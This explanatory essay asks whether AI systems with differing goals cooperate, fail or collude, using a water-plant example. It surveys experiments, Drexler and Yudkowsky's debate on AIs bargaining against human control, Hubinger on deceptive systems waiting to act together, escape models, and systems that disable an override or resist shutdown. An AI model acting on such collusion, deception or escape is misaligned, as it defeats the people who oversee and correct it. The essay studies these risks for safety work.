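If the chance of a spill is 50% and there is no watcher, closing the intake is worth 6 to the controller and leaving it open is worth 5 on average, so the controller closes it. A watcher with the same goal reports the truth, which raises the controller's average to 8.

A watcher whose only goal is supply reports a clean river every time. If the controller believes the reports, it keeps the intake open and its average falls to 5, worse than with no watcher. If the controller knows the watcher's goal, it ignores the reports and averages 6.

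Economists call such messages *cheap talk*, because they cost nothing to send and don't bind the sender. According to *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), cheap talk can in theory be informative if the two sides' interests are close enough, though people tend to reveal more than the theory predicts. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) notes that in experiments, senders passed on less information the more their preferences differed from the receivers'.

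Many real groups fall between the two cases in the table. Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment*, imagine AI agents delivering medical aid after an earthquake on behalf of a charity, two governments and a logistics company. All four want the aid to arrive, but each government wants its own citizens served first and the company wants to keep costs down. The agents' reports might be reliable about road conditions but not about who needs help most.

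### Human work groups

Research on people supports treating the two kinds of difference separately. In 1999 Karen Jehn, Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale studied 92 work groups at a household removals company. They measured informational diversity (differences in education and experience) and value diversity (disagreement about what the group's real task or mission should be). Groups with more informational diversity performed better, apparently because their members debated the work more. Groups with more value diversity had more personal conflict, and their members were less satisfied, less committed and less inclined to stay. Informational diversity was also more likely to help when members agreed on the group's aims.

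In 2007 David Harrison and Katherine Klein argued that researchers need different measures for different kinds of diversity. They called differences in opinion or values *separation*, which is greatest when a group splits into two opposite camps. Differences in knowledge are *variety*, which is greatest when every member knows something different. (Their third kind, *disparity*, concerns unequal pay or power.)

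One score can't measure both separation and variety, because a group split into two camps can have more separation but less variety than a group in which everyone differs. Suppose four people rate the importance of saving money from 1 to 7. If two answer 1 and two answer 7, the standard deviation, a common measure of separation, is 3. If they answer 1, 3, 5 and 7, it is only about 2.2. A common measure of variety is one minus the sum of the squared shares of each category. By this measure, two chemists and two engineers score 0.5, while four people from four professions score 0.75.

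Later meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, found weaker benefits than the removals study might suggest. Carsten De Dreu and Laurie Weingart (2003) found that even conflict about the task was correlated with worse team performance (−0.23). Frank de Wit, Lindred Greer and Jehn (2012) pooled 116 studies and found almost no average relationship between task conflict and performance, while personal conflict remained harmful. A much larger analysis by Lukas Wallrich and colleagues (2024) found that diversity of background, job or thinking correlated positively with team performance, but only weakly (below 0.1).

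These findings are a good reason to measure goals and knowledge separately in AI systems, but a poor guide to how large the effects will be. Value diversity harmed the removals crews partly through resentment and low morale, which may have no equivalent in a dosing system. AI groups can also resemble human groups on average while differing in detail. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) had language models repeat a large experiment on cooperation. In one network of players, the models' overall cooperation rate was fairly close to the human rate (29% against 37%), but their individual rates varied much less (a standard deviation of 0.069, against 0.170 for humans). Some of this uniformity is expected because one model controlled every player.

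### When systems share a payoff but not a convention

AI systems can fail together even when they form a team in Marschak and Radner's sense. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested this with simple games in which two players receive the same reward and can't agree on anything beforehand. In one game, the first player sees either a cat or a dog and can signal by switching a light on or off, which loses no points. The second player sees only the light and guesses the animal. The pair gains 10 points for a right guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. The first player can instead give up 5 points to remove a wall so that the second can see the animal, which guarantees a total of 5.

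Unless both players know what the light means, they are as likely to lose 10 points as to win 10 by using it, so removing the wall for a guaranteed 5 points is the better choice. But Gemini 3 Pro used "on" to mean a cat, and GPT-5.2 took it to mean a dog. Each described its own reading as the natural one. Pairs of different models scored well below 5 points.

The models did worse when told that their partner was a copy of themselves. GPT-5.2 had removed the wall about 75% of the time, but after being told this, it did so only about 5% of the time and otherwise switched on the light regardless of which animal it saw. More capable models did not reliably do better. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the safe strategy without help, while GPT-5.6 Sol chose it far less often than GPT-5.2 did.

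When both players shared a short written principle to avoid any action that depends on an arbitrary convention, the models consistently removed the wall. Across nine games, the principle reduced failures in six for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. It could also make the models too cautious, because they kept choosing the safe option in games where they could have developed a convention during play. Hayler and colleagues consider excessive caution the lesser problem, which seems right for a water plant.

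Systems that can talk to each other may still fail to notice that their conventions differ. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) gave pairs of models a maze in which each could see only about half the squares and both had to agree on every move. Nearly all of the 32 models tested did worse with a copy of themselves than alone. In one failure, one copy of Grok 3 gave positions as row then column, and the other gave them as column then row. The start and the goal were at (1,1) and (5,5), which are the same in either order, so the mismatch was not obvious at first.

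Copies of one model can therefore have mismatched conventions, though the problem is probably more common between different models. The odds of any disagreement were 40% lower in pairs of copies than in mixed pairs. Speaking order also affected results. OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini together scored 0.77 out of 1 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when it spoke second. The second speaker tended to imitate the first one's format, and o3's opening messages defined the coordinates and symbols clearly. Even a single opening message from o3 improved the results of two weaker models. Designers who can't fix a format in advance should let the clearest communicator go first.

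### The stag hunt

The contrast between mixed and similar groups is sharpest in a game called the stag hunt. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had four models choose at the same time between hunting a stag and a hare. If all four hunt the stag, each gets 10 points. If anyone chooses the hare, the stag hunters get nothing and each hare hunter gets 3.

| Group | Chose the stag without communication | Chose the stag after each model sent one word |
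|---|---|---|
| Four models from different families | 0% | 96.7% |
| Two pairs, each from one family | 52.2% | 100% |

The hare is worth 3 points whatever the others do, so hunting the stag has the higher expected score only if the chance that all three partners join in is above 30%. If they decide independently, each must be at least 67% likely to choose the stag. A model can therefore have the goal of achieving the best outcome for everyone, estimate that each partner is more likely than not to cooperate, and still sensibly choose the hare.

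This points to missing conventions more than conflicting goals. Each model was told to maximise its own score, but all four do best when they all hunt the stag, and none can gain by leaving a successful hunt. If their goals had conflicted, one non-binding word would probably not have been enough to coordinate them. The most common word in the successful rounds was "stag". But this was a small pilot study with older models, and the paired groups contained only two families, so part of their advantage may depend on which families played.

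Similarity helps less when systems need to do different things. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) found that copies of one model tend to choose the same action. This helps in a stag hunt but hurts when one of them has to give way, as when two plants' systems both try to order the last delivery of coagulant. A rule about who goes first would fix this without making the systems less alike.

Mixed groups don't always do badly. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) tested teams of models on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. Teams of only Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points, and teams of only o4-mini averaged 11.3. Teams that combined the two scored in between, though the evidence is preliminary. Mixing the models seems to have done no harm beyond the effect of including a weaker player.

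### Copies that withheld information

Researchers need to know how well copies of one model work together before they attribute poor teamwork to diversity. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, gave ten copies of the same model tasks that required information held by the others. Sharing was free, senders kept the information they shared, and every agent was told to maximise the group's total revenue. A simple program completed about 204 tasks by always asking for what it needed, answering every request and submitting finished work. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79% as many, o3-mini 50% and the more capable o3 only 17%.

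To find out why, the researchers automated half of the exchange. o3 reached 95% of the maximum when a program answered every request, but only 15% when a program made the requests and o3 had to answer them. So o3 could do the work but often failed to share the information it had.

The explanation fits o3-mini less well. The model also did badly when a program made the requests, reaching only 17%, although it had answered 95% of requests in the ordinary runs. The stream of automatic requests may itself have changed its behaviour.

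Each agent earned revenue only from the tasks it submitted, so sharing information helped meet the written goal but did not raise the agent's own score. A small bonus for each truthful answer greatly improved the models that had been withholding information. Giving systems the same written goal therefore does not ensure that they cooperate, even when the systems are identical. The designer also has to check whether each system helps others when it gets no credit for doing so.

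### Groups with mixed motives

Communication can be harmful when members' interests conflict. Madmoun and Lahlou also tested a game in which four players put tokens into a shared pot. The pot is multiplied by a fixed number and divided equally, and players can then pay to punish one another. When the multiple was 1.6, a player got back only 0.4 of each token they contributed. One-word messages raised contributions from 48% to 71% of the tokens, but the average payoff fell by almost a third because players who signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment.

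When contributions are multiplied by 4, a contributor gets the whole token back and so loses nothing by contributing. Contributions then rose to 100% and payoffs increased by about 5%. The same kind of message helped when interests coincided and did harm when they didn't, as one would expect from the two watchers.

A few experiments varied the agents' motives directly. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, simulated ten agents fishing from one lake. The first agents they tested followed simple numerical rules, and the researchers made them altruistic or selfish by giving them different starting limits on their catch. When fish bred slowly, altruistic groups lasted longest. When fish bred quickly, mixed groups did best, because groups made up only of altruists could catch too little and starve.

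The agents copied successful neighbours, so a mixed group did well because it started with a range of strategies and then converged on a good one. Agents with one shared goal could also start with a range of strategies, so this result is weaker evidence for the benefits of goal diversity than it seems.

Mixed groups also had no consistent advantage when language models replaced the rule-based agents. With fast-breeding fish, the choice of model explained 28% of the variation in how long groups survived, while the share of altruists explained 2%. The models were given short statements of altruistic or selfish values, which may have mattered less than behavior learned in training.

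Selfishness can do more damage in larger groups. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) to write strategies for three games, some for the good of the group and some for the player alone. They then simulated 512 users who tended to switch to whatever was earning others more. The table shows the resulting welfare on a scale from the worst possible total (0%) to the best (100%).

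| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective strategies at the end, groups of 4 | Collective strategies at the end, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributing to a shared pot | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Preventing a disaster together | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Harvesting a shared resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

In small groups, chance sometimes puts cooperative players together, and they do well enough for others to copy them. In a group of 64 this almost never happens, so selfish players nearly always do better. The result applies to markets in which many owners choose their own systems. A water company that chooses all of its systems and doesn't replace them with whichever scores best does not face the same pressure toward selfishness.

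Selfishness generally does harm, but the disaster game is an exception. The group avoids the disaster if half its members contribute, and any further contributions are wasted. Before any imitation, groups did best when about half of their strategies were collective, because wholly collective groups contributed too much. But members need only take different roles, and a convention that half of them contribute in each round would give the same result without anyone having to be selfish.

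A minority may be enough to destabilise a group. *Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated a community of 25 GPT-4o agents that had to gather resources to survive and could help, deceive or attack one another. The population quickly collapsed when every agent was instructed to disregard benevolence. The abrupt change came when only about a quarter of the agents had this instruction, and the true threshold could be lower because the study tested steps of 25 percentage points. For an emphasis on power, the abrupt change came at about 75%, so the harm depends on which value differs as well as on how many members differ.

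Differences in values among AI systems may shrink when the systems interact. *Beyond Alignment* (2026) compared groups built from 18 models and instructed to represent 19 cultures. Using several base models made the groups' values more varied, though still less varied than people's. Discussion then pushed the agents towards consensus. A tester should therefore measure the systems' goals again after they have worked together, because testing them separately beforehand may overstate how much they differ.

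### Whether different goals would stop AI systems from cooperating against people

Cooperation among the systems was desirable in all of these experiments. If several systems had harmful goals, people would want them to fail to cooperate. Researchers disagree about whether differences between very capable systems would prevent such cooperation.

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, argues that people could safely use systems more capable than themselves without trusting any one of them. Some would propose plans, and others would look for flaws in them. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler lists conditions that make secret cooperation difficult:

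- There are many systems, and a single one that refuses to take part can expose the rest.
- The systems have different training histories and opposed tasks, such as author and critic.
- They can communicate only through a few limited channels.
- Each makes single decisions, without a long series of exchanges in which to build trust.
- They don't share knowledge of their wider situation.

Drexler adds that good engineering already favours most of these conditions, since varied critics find more mistakes. He claims that some arrangement of this kind would work, so the failure of a badly arranged group doesn't refute him.

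Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, thinks it is hubris to expect to stop twenty systems far more intelligent than people from cooperating if they would all benefit. The systems would not need similar goals, because almost any two can gain from a bargain unless their goals are exactly opposed.

For example, suppose a system values getting its own way at 1 and every other outcome at 0, and expects only 0.1 while people remain in control. A deal that gives it and a partner each an even chance of getting its way is worth 0.5 to the system, even though the partner wants something completely different. The deal is worse than leaving people in control only if the partner's success is about as bad for the system as its own success is good. If the、partner's success is worth −1 to the system, the deal is worth 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, which is less than 0.1.

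One objection is that the same reasoning gives the systems a motive to bargain with people, and that a system that partly shares human aims would prefer to do so. Yudkowsky replies that people would be left out, because a bargain requires each side to predict whether the other will keep it. Very capable systems might be able to predict one another, but people could not predict them.

The argument that different goals alone are weak protection is persuasive, because systems with different goals can still bargain. But most of Drexler's conditions limit things other than goals: what the systems know, what they can say to one another, and how many would have to take part. The disagreement therefore comes down to whether such limits would hold against systems more capable than the people who designed them, which nobody has tested.

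Experiments with current models partly support each side. In the stag hunt, models from four families went from no cooperation to almost complete cooperation after exchanging one word each, so having different developers is little obstacle to cooperation when systems can communicate and all stand to gain. In the game with the light, models with no earlier agreement failed at a very simple task. Limits on communication and shared history therefore seem to matter more than the variety of the systems. But today's coordination failures are not a dependable safeguard, since a short written principle or a small bonus reduced them.

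A communication channel that prevents a mix-up over units could also help harmful systems cooperate. At the water plant, a narrow, fixed format is a reasonable compromise. If the checking system receives only the sensor readings and a proposed dose in milligrams per litre, it has enough information to find a mistake, and the dosing system has little room to send it anything else.

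## Whether to let goals differ on purpose

Restricting communication between AI systems is one way to stop them from working together against people. Another is to give them different goals on purpose, so that a harmful goal in one isn't shared by all the rest. Whether this makes a set of systems safer depends on how many systems with harmful goals it takes to do harm.

### All, most or one

Suppose each goal a developer gives an AI system has a 10% chance of turning out harmful. Five copies of one system have the same goal, so either all five are harmful or none is. Five systems with independent goals are almost never all harmful, but often at least one is.

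| Five systems | All five harmful | At least three harmful | At least one harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies with one goal | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Independent goals | 0.001% | 0.86% | 41% |
| Independent goals, plus a 2% chance of a shared cause | 2% | 2.5% | 36% |

In the last row, a single cause, such as bad data that every developer used, makes all five systems harmful 2% of the time. Each system still has a 10% chance of being harmful overall, so the average number of harmful systems is 0.5 in all three rows. Varying the goals makes harmful systems less likely to occur together, but no less common.

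Which column matters depends on what the systems are allowed to do. If each of five systems at the water plant can open the chemical valves on its own, one harmful system is enough to cause a disaster, so copies are safer. If a simple controller takes the median of five doses, three systems must be harmful to control the result, and independent goals cut that risk from 10% to under 1%. (A harmful minority can still exploit the honest systems' mistakes.) If the five only audit the dosing, and any of them can call an engineer, a dangerous dose goes unreported only when all five stay silent. But with independent goals, there is a 41% chance that at least one auditor is harmful and could wear the engineer out with false alarms.

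A designer can therefore change the relevant column by changing the systems' permissions, which is usually easier than changing their goals.

The advantage of independent goals also depends on the 10% chance that each goal is harmful. If that chance were 60%, five copies of one system would have a harmful majority 60% of the time, and five independent systems would have one 68% of the time.

### Whether advanced systems will be alike anyway

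Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2020 that the first advanced AI systems will probably resemble the copies in the table. Training such a system costs far more than running it, so its developer will run many copies, and most other organisations will buy access instead of training their own. Those that compete will imitate the method that worked, because a failed training run is expensive. The first system will also help build its successors, which will tend to inherit its alignment or lack of it.

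If so, the world is unlikely to contain aligned and misaligned systems at the same time, and almost everything depends on whether the first one is aligned. Hubinger also expected fewer warnings. A lone deceptive system might act too early, and so reveal itself, because its developer could replace it or a rival could act first. If all the deceptive systems have similar goals, they can wait until they are likely to succeed together.

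Rohin Shah's main objection was that "alike" is too vague. Shah expected systems to share their algorithms but not their post-training data, and thought alignment depends heavily on that data. Shah still expected systems to end up similarly aligned, because people would work to make them safe. Hubinger replied that post-training matters less once a system is general enough, because adapting it to a new task then mostly specifies which task to do and leaves its underlying aim unchanged.

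Later experiments partly support each of them. Emergent misalignment favours Shah, since a little extra training was enough to change a model's general character. But the CoinRun programs all learned the same wrong goal, which matches Hubinger's expectation that one training process tends to produce similar unintended goals.

Shah also denied that similar systems will necessarily cooperate, since people are built alike and still fail to strike bargains. Even identical systems can conflict if their preferences refer to themselves. For example, two copies might each want the last coagulant delivery for their own plant. Hubinger accepted that systems might have such preferences, but thought bargaining between aligned systems was less dangerous than bargaining between an aligned system and a misaligned one.

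Shah thought similarity among AI systems would mainly remove one source of warnings, AI systems exposing each other. He thought people could still catch a clumsy deceiver or demonstrate the problem in a laboratory. He and Hubinger disagreed partly because they defined "warning" differently. Hubinger counted only real harm from a system in use, while Shah counted anything that could persuade experts.

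In *The importance of AI character*, MacAskill and Davidson (2026) point to meaningful differences between Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok, but expect a handful of leading companies to copy each other's successes. A designer who wants independent goals probably can't get them just by buying from several suppliers.

### The proposal to let misaligned systems compete

The most direct argument for different goals is *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026), published in *PNAS Nexus*. It argues that perfect alignment is mathematically impossible and proposes "agentic neurodivergence", which means managing misalignment by running many competing systems, each partly aligned with people. One system might aim for the best total outcome, another might follow fixed rules, and others might seek truth or novelty. King's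 College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* compares the idea to a natural ecosystem and adds that no single system would be allowed to dominate.

Their impossibility argument relies on Alan Turing's result that no program can determine, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop. Their supplementary information describes an AI system that simulates another program and settles on a constant answer only if that program stops. A method that could always predict whether such a system settles would solve Turing's problem, so no such method exists.

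Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept this kind of proof but draw a different conclusion. The proof rules out a test that works on every possible AI system, but a developer can still build a particular system with a guarantee. In their simplest design, a separate program judges each output and replaces any it rejects with a default it approves. The guarantee holds whatever the AI system is like inside, provided the system always finishes its calculation, so they would also impose a fixed limit on its running time.

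At the water plant, the judge could be a symbolic checker with a safe standard dose to fall back on. This would guarantee a dose within the permitted range, but a wrong dose inside that range would still pass. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that writing a good judge is the main difficulty. Still, the lack of a test that works for every system does not imply that every system will be misaligned. The theorem is also no reason to prefer a competing group, since no program could determine for every such group whether it will stay harmless.

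### What the debate experiment measured

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues tested their idea in ten debates on ethical questions, such as how to stop the exploitation of nature "even if it requires radical changes to human civilisation". In one version of the debates, GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama and Grok debated while a human expert tried to change their positions. In the other, open models debated, and two of them, Mistral-OpenOrca and TinyLlama, had instructions to argue for contrarian or extreme views. The provocations came 30%, 50% and 70% of the way through each debate.

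The researchers collected 1,029 comments and scored how stable each debater's opinion was. The first group rarely changed opinion. The open models did so far more often, and their comments fell into more than 12 clusters of meaning. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that open models produce a more diverse and therefore more resilient ecosystem.

The experiment doesn't support the word "resilient". It measured what models wrote in debates, and no system had the chance to cause harm or to prevent another from causing it. The two versions used different models and different types of provocateur, so the cause of the difference in their results is unclear. The experiment also didn't include a comparison group whose members all had the same goal.

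The stability score is also a loose measure of opinion. According to the earlier version of the paper, *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025), 40% of the score depends on meaning, 30% on emotional tone and 30% on the complexity of the text. A debater that keeps the same view but writes in an angrier and more complex way could therefore appear to have changed its mind.

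The open models' changes could just as well be a weakness. The two provocateurs made more comments that the researchers classed as very risky or harmful to humans, and shifted the other models' positions. In a real group, one extreme member with that much influence would be a hazard. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues recognise part of this problem when they say open models need more governance.

### Whether joint harm falls exponentially

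The supplement also claims that the probability of every system adopting harmful behaviour falls exponentially as systems are added, "assuming orthogonal objectives". If each of n systems is harmful with probability p, independently of the others, all n are harmful with probability pⁿ.

AI systems with orthogonal, or unrelated, goals can still turn harmful together. Suppose three systems run a water plant, and one aims for cheap water, another for clear water and the third for quiet pumps. Each would achieve more of its goal if the plant's staff could no longer override the systems. All three might therefore disable the override, so the chance of joint harm could be close to p, the chance that a single system turns harmful, instead of the p³ expected if they turned harmful independently.

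A shared cause in training has a similar effect. In the opening table, a 2% chance of such a cause raises the probability that all five systems are harmful from 0.001% to 2%, and adding more systems cannot bring it below 2%.

The formula also gives only the chance that every system is harmful. The chance that at least one is harmful, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, rises with each system added and reaches 88% for twenty systems with p at 10%. The formula also offers little reassurance unless p is well below 1. If misalignment is inevitable, the argument works only if most misaligned systems are harmless. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues distinguish misaligned systems from hostile ones, but they don't estimate how many would be hostile.

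### Whether the others could stop a harmful system

The proposal also assumes that competing systems would restrain a harmful one. The blog post *“Redundant” AI alignment* models this with many instances of a superhuman AI, each told to look after a different person. Each instance has some level of capability and some chance of going out of control. When one does, the others can shut it down if their combined strength exceeds its own.

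If the other systems can't combine their strength at all, only the most capable system can escape. The risk is then the chance that that system goes out of control, and adding more systems doesn't reduce it. Adding them increases the risk if more capable systems are more likely to go out of control. If the other systems can add their strengths together perfectly, having more systems almost always reduces the risk.

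Between these extremes, the model multiplies the total strength of M cooperating systems by M⁻ᶜ, where a larger c means they lose more strength in coordinating, and by a, which is below 1 if escaping is easier than catching. Suppose one of ten equally capable systems goes out of control. If c is 0.5, the other nine have the strength of 9 × 9⁻⁰·⁵ = 3 systems. If a is also 0.37, a typical value under the post's assumptions, that falls to about 1.1, which is only just enough to stop the tenth.

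The post assigns each system an average 5% chance of going out of control and simulates many values of c and a. While the systems have fairly similar capabilities, the estimated chance of a catastrophe is at most 15% with ten systems (95% confidence) and about 1% or less with 200. After the systems have improved for some time, the chance can easily exceed 10% even with 200, because the post assumes that each improvement multiplies a system's capability, so the strongest systems pull further ahead.

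These numbers are illustrations, since nobody has measured c or a for such systems. The model also assumes that systems fail independently and that harmful systems don't help one another, although systems with different goals can cooperate when they all stand to gain. Both assumptions may make redundancy look safer than it is. The post recommends redundancy as an early precaution that will probably lose its effect, perhaps quickly.

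### The argument from moral uncertainty

Another argument for giving AI systems different goals is that nobody knows which values are right. If every powerful system has the same values and those values contain a mistake, there may be no one left to notice it.

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* (2026) tries to put numbers on a related question. Forethought, a research organisation, asks how many people should share power over the long-term future after AI transforms the world. Its answer is roughly 10,000 to 1,000,000, if they differ from one another as much as randomly chosen people do. It identifies several benefits:

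- A larger group is more likely to include someone strongly committed to the right values. If most others care little about distant resources, that person could obtain a large share of them by trade. Forethought guesses that between 1 in 4 and 1 in a million people would qualify.
- People can agree to pay for something they all value a little. If each values a unit spent on the shared good at m times a unit spent on a private one, the deal pays once the group has at least 1/m members. With m at 0.001, that takes 1,000 people.
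- People who disagree as equals can improve one another's thinking. Most of this gain comes from going from one powerholder to between 10 and 100. A champion of a rare view might also contribute an idea that everyone else has missed, which makes larger groups useful, up to about 10,000.

But a larger group is also more likely to include a "destroyer", someone willing to ruin the future for everyone. If one person in a million is a destroyer, a group of 10,000 has a 1% chance of including one, and a group of a million has a 63% chance. Forethought thinks it fairly unlikely that one person could do so much damage alone. When it adds destroyers to its model of people committed to the right values, the best group size is about 10,000.

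Forethought warns that its results depend heavily on guesses, and it suspects that the true optimum is larger, partly because concentrated power is unfair. Its figures are about people, though, and don't transfer to a small set of AI systems. Most of the benefits of variety require hundreds or thousands of members, while one destructive member can be enough to do the damage. If 1 in 10,000 possible goals were exceptionally good, five systems with random goals would have only a 0.05% chance of including one. If each system had a 10% chance of being harmful, the five would have a 41% chance of including a harmful one.

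The benefit to people's thinking also doesn't require systems that act on different values. Forethought observes that a powerholder could instruct AI systems to build the best case for every known set of values and to invent new ones. An adviser that argues for an unfamiliar view on request can contribute the same idea as one that holds it, without trying to put it into practice. Since people can get this benefit by hearing varied arguments, it is only a weak reason to vary the systems' goals.

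There is also a political reason for variety. MacAskill and Davidson think the best world probably contains AI systems with many different characters, and they warn that a system which seems to carry the values of one company or country could provoke a backlash or even conflict. This is a good argument against letting one company's values govern everyone's systems, but it is much less relevant to the backup systems inside one water plant, whose owner is entitled to decide what they are for.

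Varied values don't make a group more representative of people, either. *Beyond Alignment*, the study of groups instructed to represent 19 cultures, measured how varied the groups' values were and how well they matched the values of the people represented. Across 18 groups, the correlation between the two was only −0.12. Someone who wants a representative group has to measure how well it matches people's values separately.

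### One goal instilled by several methods

As a middle course, a developer can choose one goal and use different methods to instil it in different systems. If one method fails, the others may still have worked. The developer doesn't intend any goal diversity, but gets some whenever a method fails.

Under a median or majority rule, making systems by independent methods with a shared aim can keep most of the safety of independent goals, if the methods are of similar quality. Suppose three systems decide by majority and the best method produces a harmful goal 10% of the time. Three copies of a system made by that method have a harmful majority 10% of the time. Replacing two of the copies with systems made by independent methods that fail 20% of the time lowers the figure to 7.2%. If those methods fail 30% of the time, the figure rises to 13.2%, so the three copies are safer.

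The methods also have to fail for different reasons. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask when that is likely. They consider using several methods together to protect against one catastrophe, but the same reasoning applies to using a different method for each system.

They compare seven methods under seven conditions that might defeat them. The table shows their judgements for four:

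- *Human feedback* rewards answers that people rate highly.
- *Debate* trains two systems to argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- *Representation engineering* finds patterns of internal activity linked to ideas such as honesty, and changes them.
- *Scientist AI* is a proposed kind of system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals in the world.

| Condition | Human feedback | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI |
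|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept extra cost or weaker performance | Holds | Unclear | Holds | May fail |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | May fail | May fail | Holds | Unclear |
| The system learns early in training to fake good behaviour | May fail | Holds | May fail | Holds |
| AI systems collude | Holds | May fail | Holds | Unclear |
| Narrow training causes emergent misalignment | May fail | May fail | Holds | Holds |
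| Judging an answer is no easier than producing it | May fail | May fail | Holds | Holds |
| Good behaviour doesn't carry over to new situations | May fail | May fail | May fail | Holds |

Two other methods are poor complements to human feedback because they share all five of its weaknesses and are also vulnerable to collusion. One uses an AI system to rate answers according to written principles, and the other has a weaker model supervise a stronger one. If a developer trained three dosing systems, one with each method, a single early tendency to deceive could defeat all three methods despite the apparent variety.

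Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better. Under every condition in the table except the last, at least one of the two should still work. Dung and Mai recommend research on combining them, though they know of no leading general-purpose model that has been trained with debate. Scientist AI has few weaknesses, but developers may refuse to pay for it. The seventh method, in which a person repeatedly breaks hard tasks into parts for weaker AI systems, is harder to place because Dung and Mai mark it as free of problems with deception and collusion in their summary table but say in their discussion that it may be prone to both.

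Dung and Mai stress that all of these judgements are exploratory, and nobody has measured how often the methods fail together. Two methods that share a weakness may still fail on different occasions. The comparison is more useful for ruling out bad combinations than for calculating how safe a good one is.

MacAskill and Davidson suggest spreading the risk within each system too. A developer could aim for several separate safety traits, such as honesty, deference to humans and a lack of concern for the distant future, so that failing to instil one might not be catastrophic. But emergent misalignment shows that traits which seem separate to a developer may fail together.

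Varying the training method protects against failures to instil a goal, but it doesn't help if the goal itself is wrong. If the water company tells every developer to keep the outlet meter reading clear, then human feedback, debate and any other method that works will all produce systems whose goal is a clear meter reading. So the company still has to check the goal before training begins.

### Which differences are safe to allow

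AI systems can share a goal without being identical. In *Position*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) want every AI system to aim for competence within fixed limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Within those limits, systems may differ in language, style, conventions and how they weigh legitimate values against each other. Effectiveness doesn't justify breaking the limits, so a system may write a persuasive sales pitch but may not invent a customer's testimonial.

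Systems that serve different people can have different goals, but systems that serve as backups for each other need tighter rules. For example, two water companies can reasonably want different balances between cost and water clarity. Two systems that back each other up at one plant should both use the balance its owner chose, because otherwise the chemical dose would depend on which system happened to be running. They also need to use the same conventions when they exchange messages.

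| Difference | Example at the plant | Whether to allow it |
|---|---|---|
| Taste | One system writes longer reports | Yes, except in messages to other systems |
| Role | One proposes doses and another looks for errors | Yes, if both are rewarded for getting the dose right |
| Legitimate trade-off | One accepts a higher cost for clearer water | Between plants, but not between backups |
| Honesty | One hides a failed sensor | No |
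| Accepting correction | One resists being switched off or retrained | No |
| Harm | One underdoses to save money | No |

Roles need the most care, because a badly chosen reward can turn a role into a separate goal. If the developer rewards the checking system for every dose it rejects, it will reject a correct dose of 40 even when it agrees with the dosing system about the river. If the developer rewards it for correct verdicts instead, the two systems can share a goal while performing different roles.

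The reason to insist that a system accept correction is that the designer will get some of the other rows wrong. If staff notice that a system weighs cost too heavily, they can retrain it if it accepts correction, but if it resists, they may be unable to fix that or any other fault.
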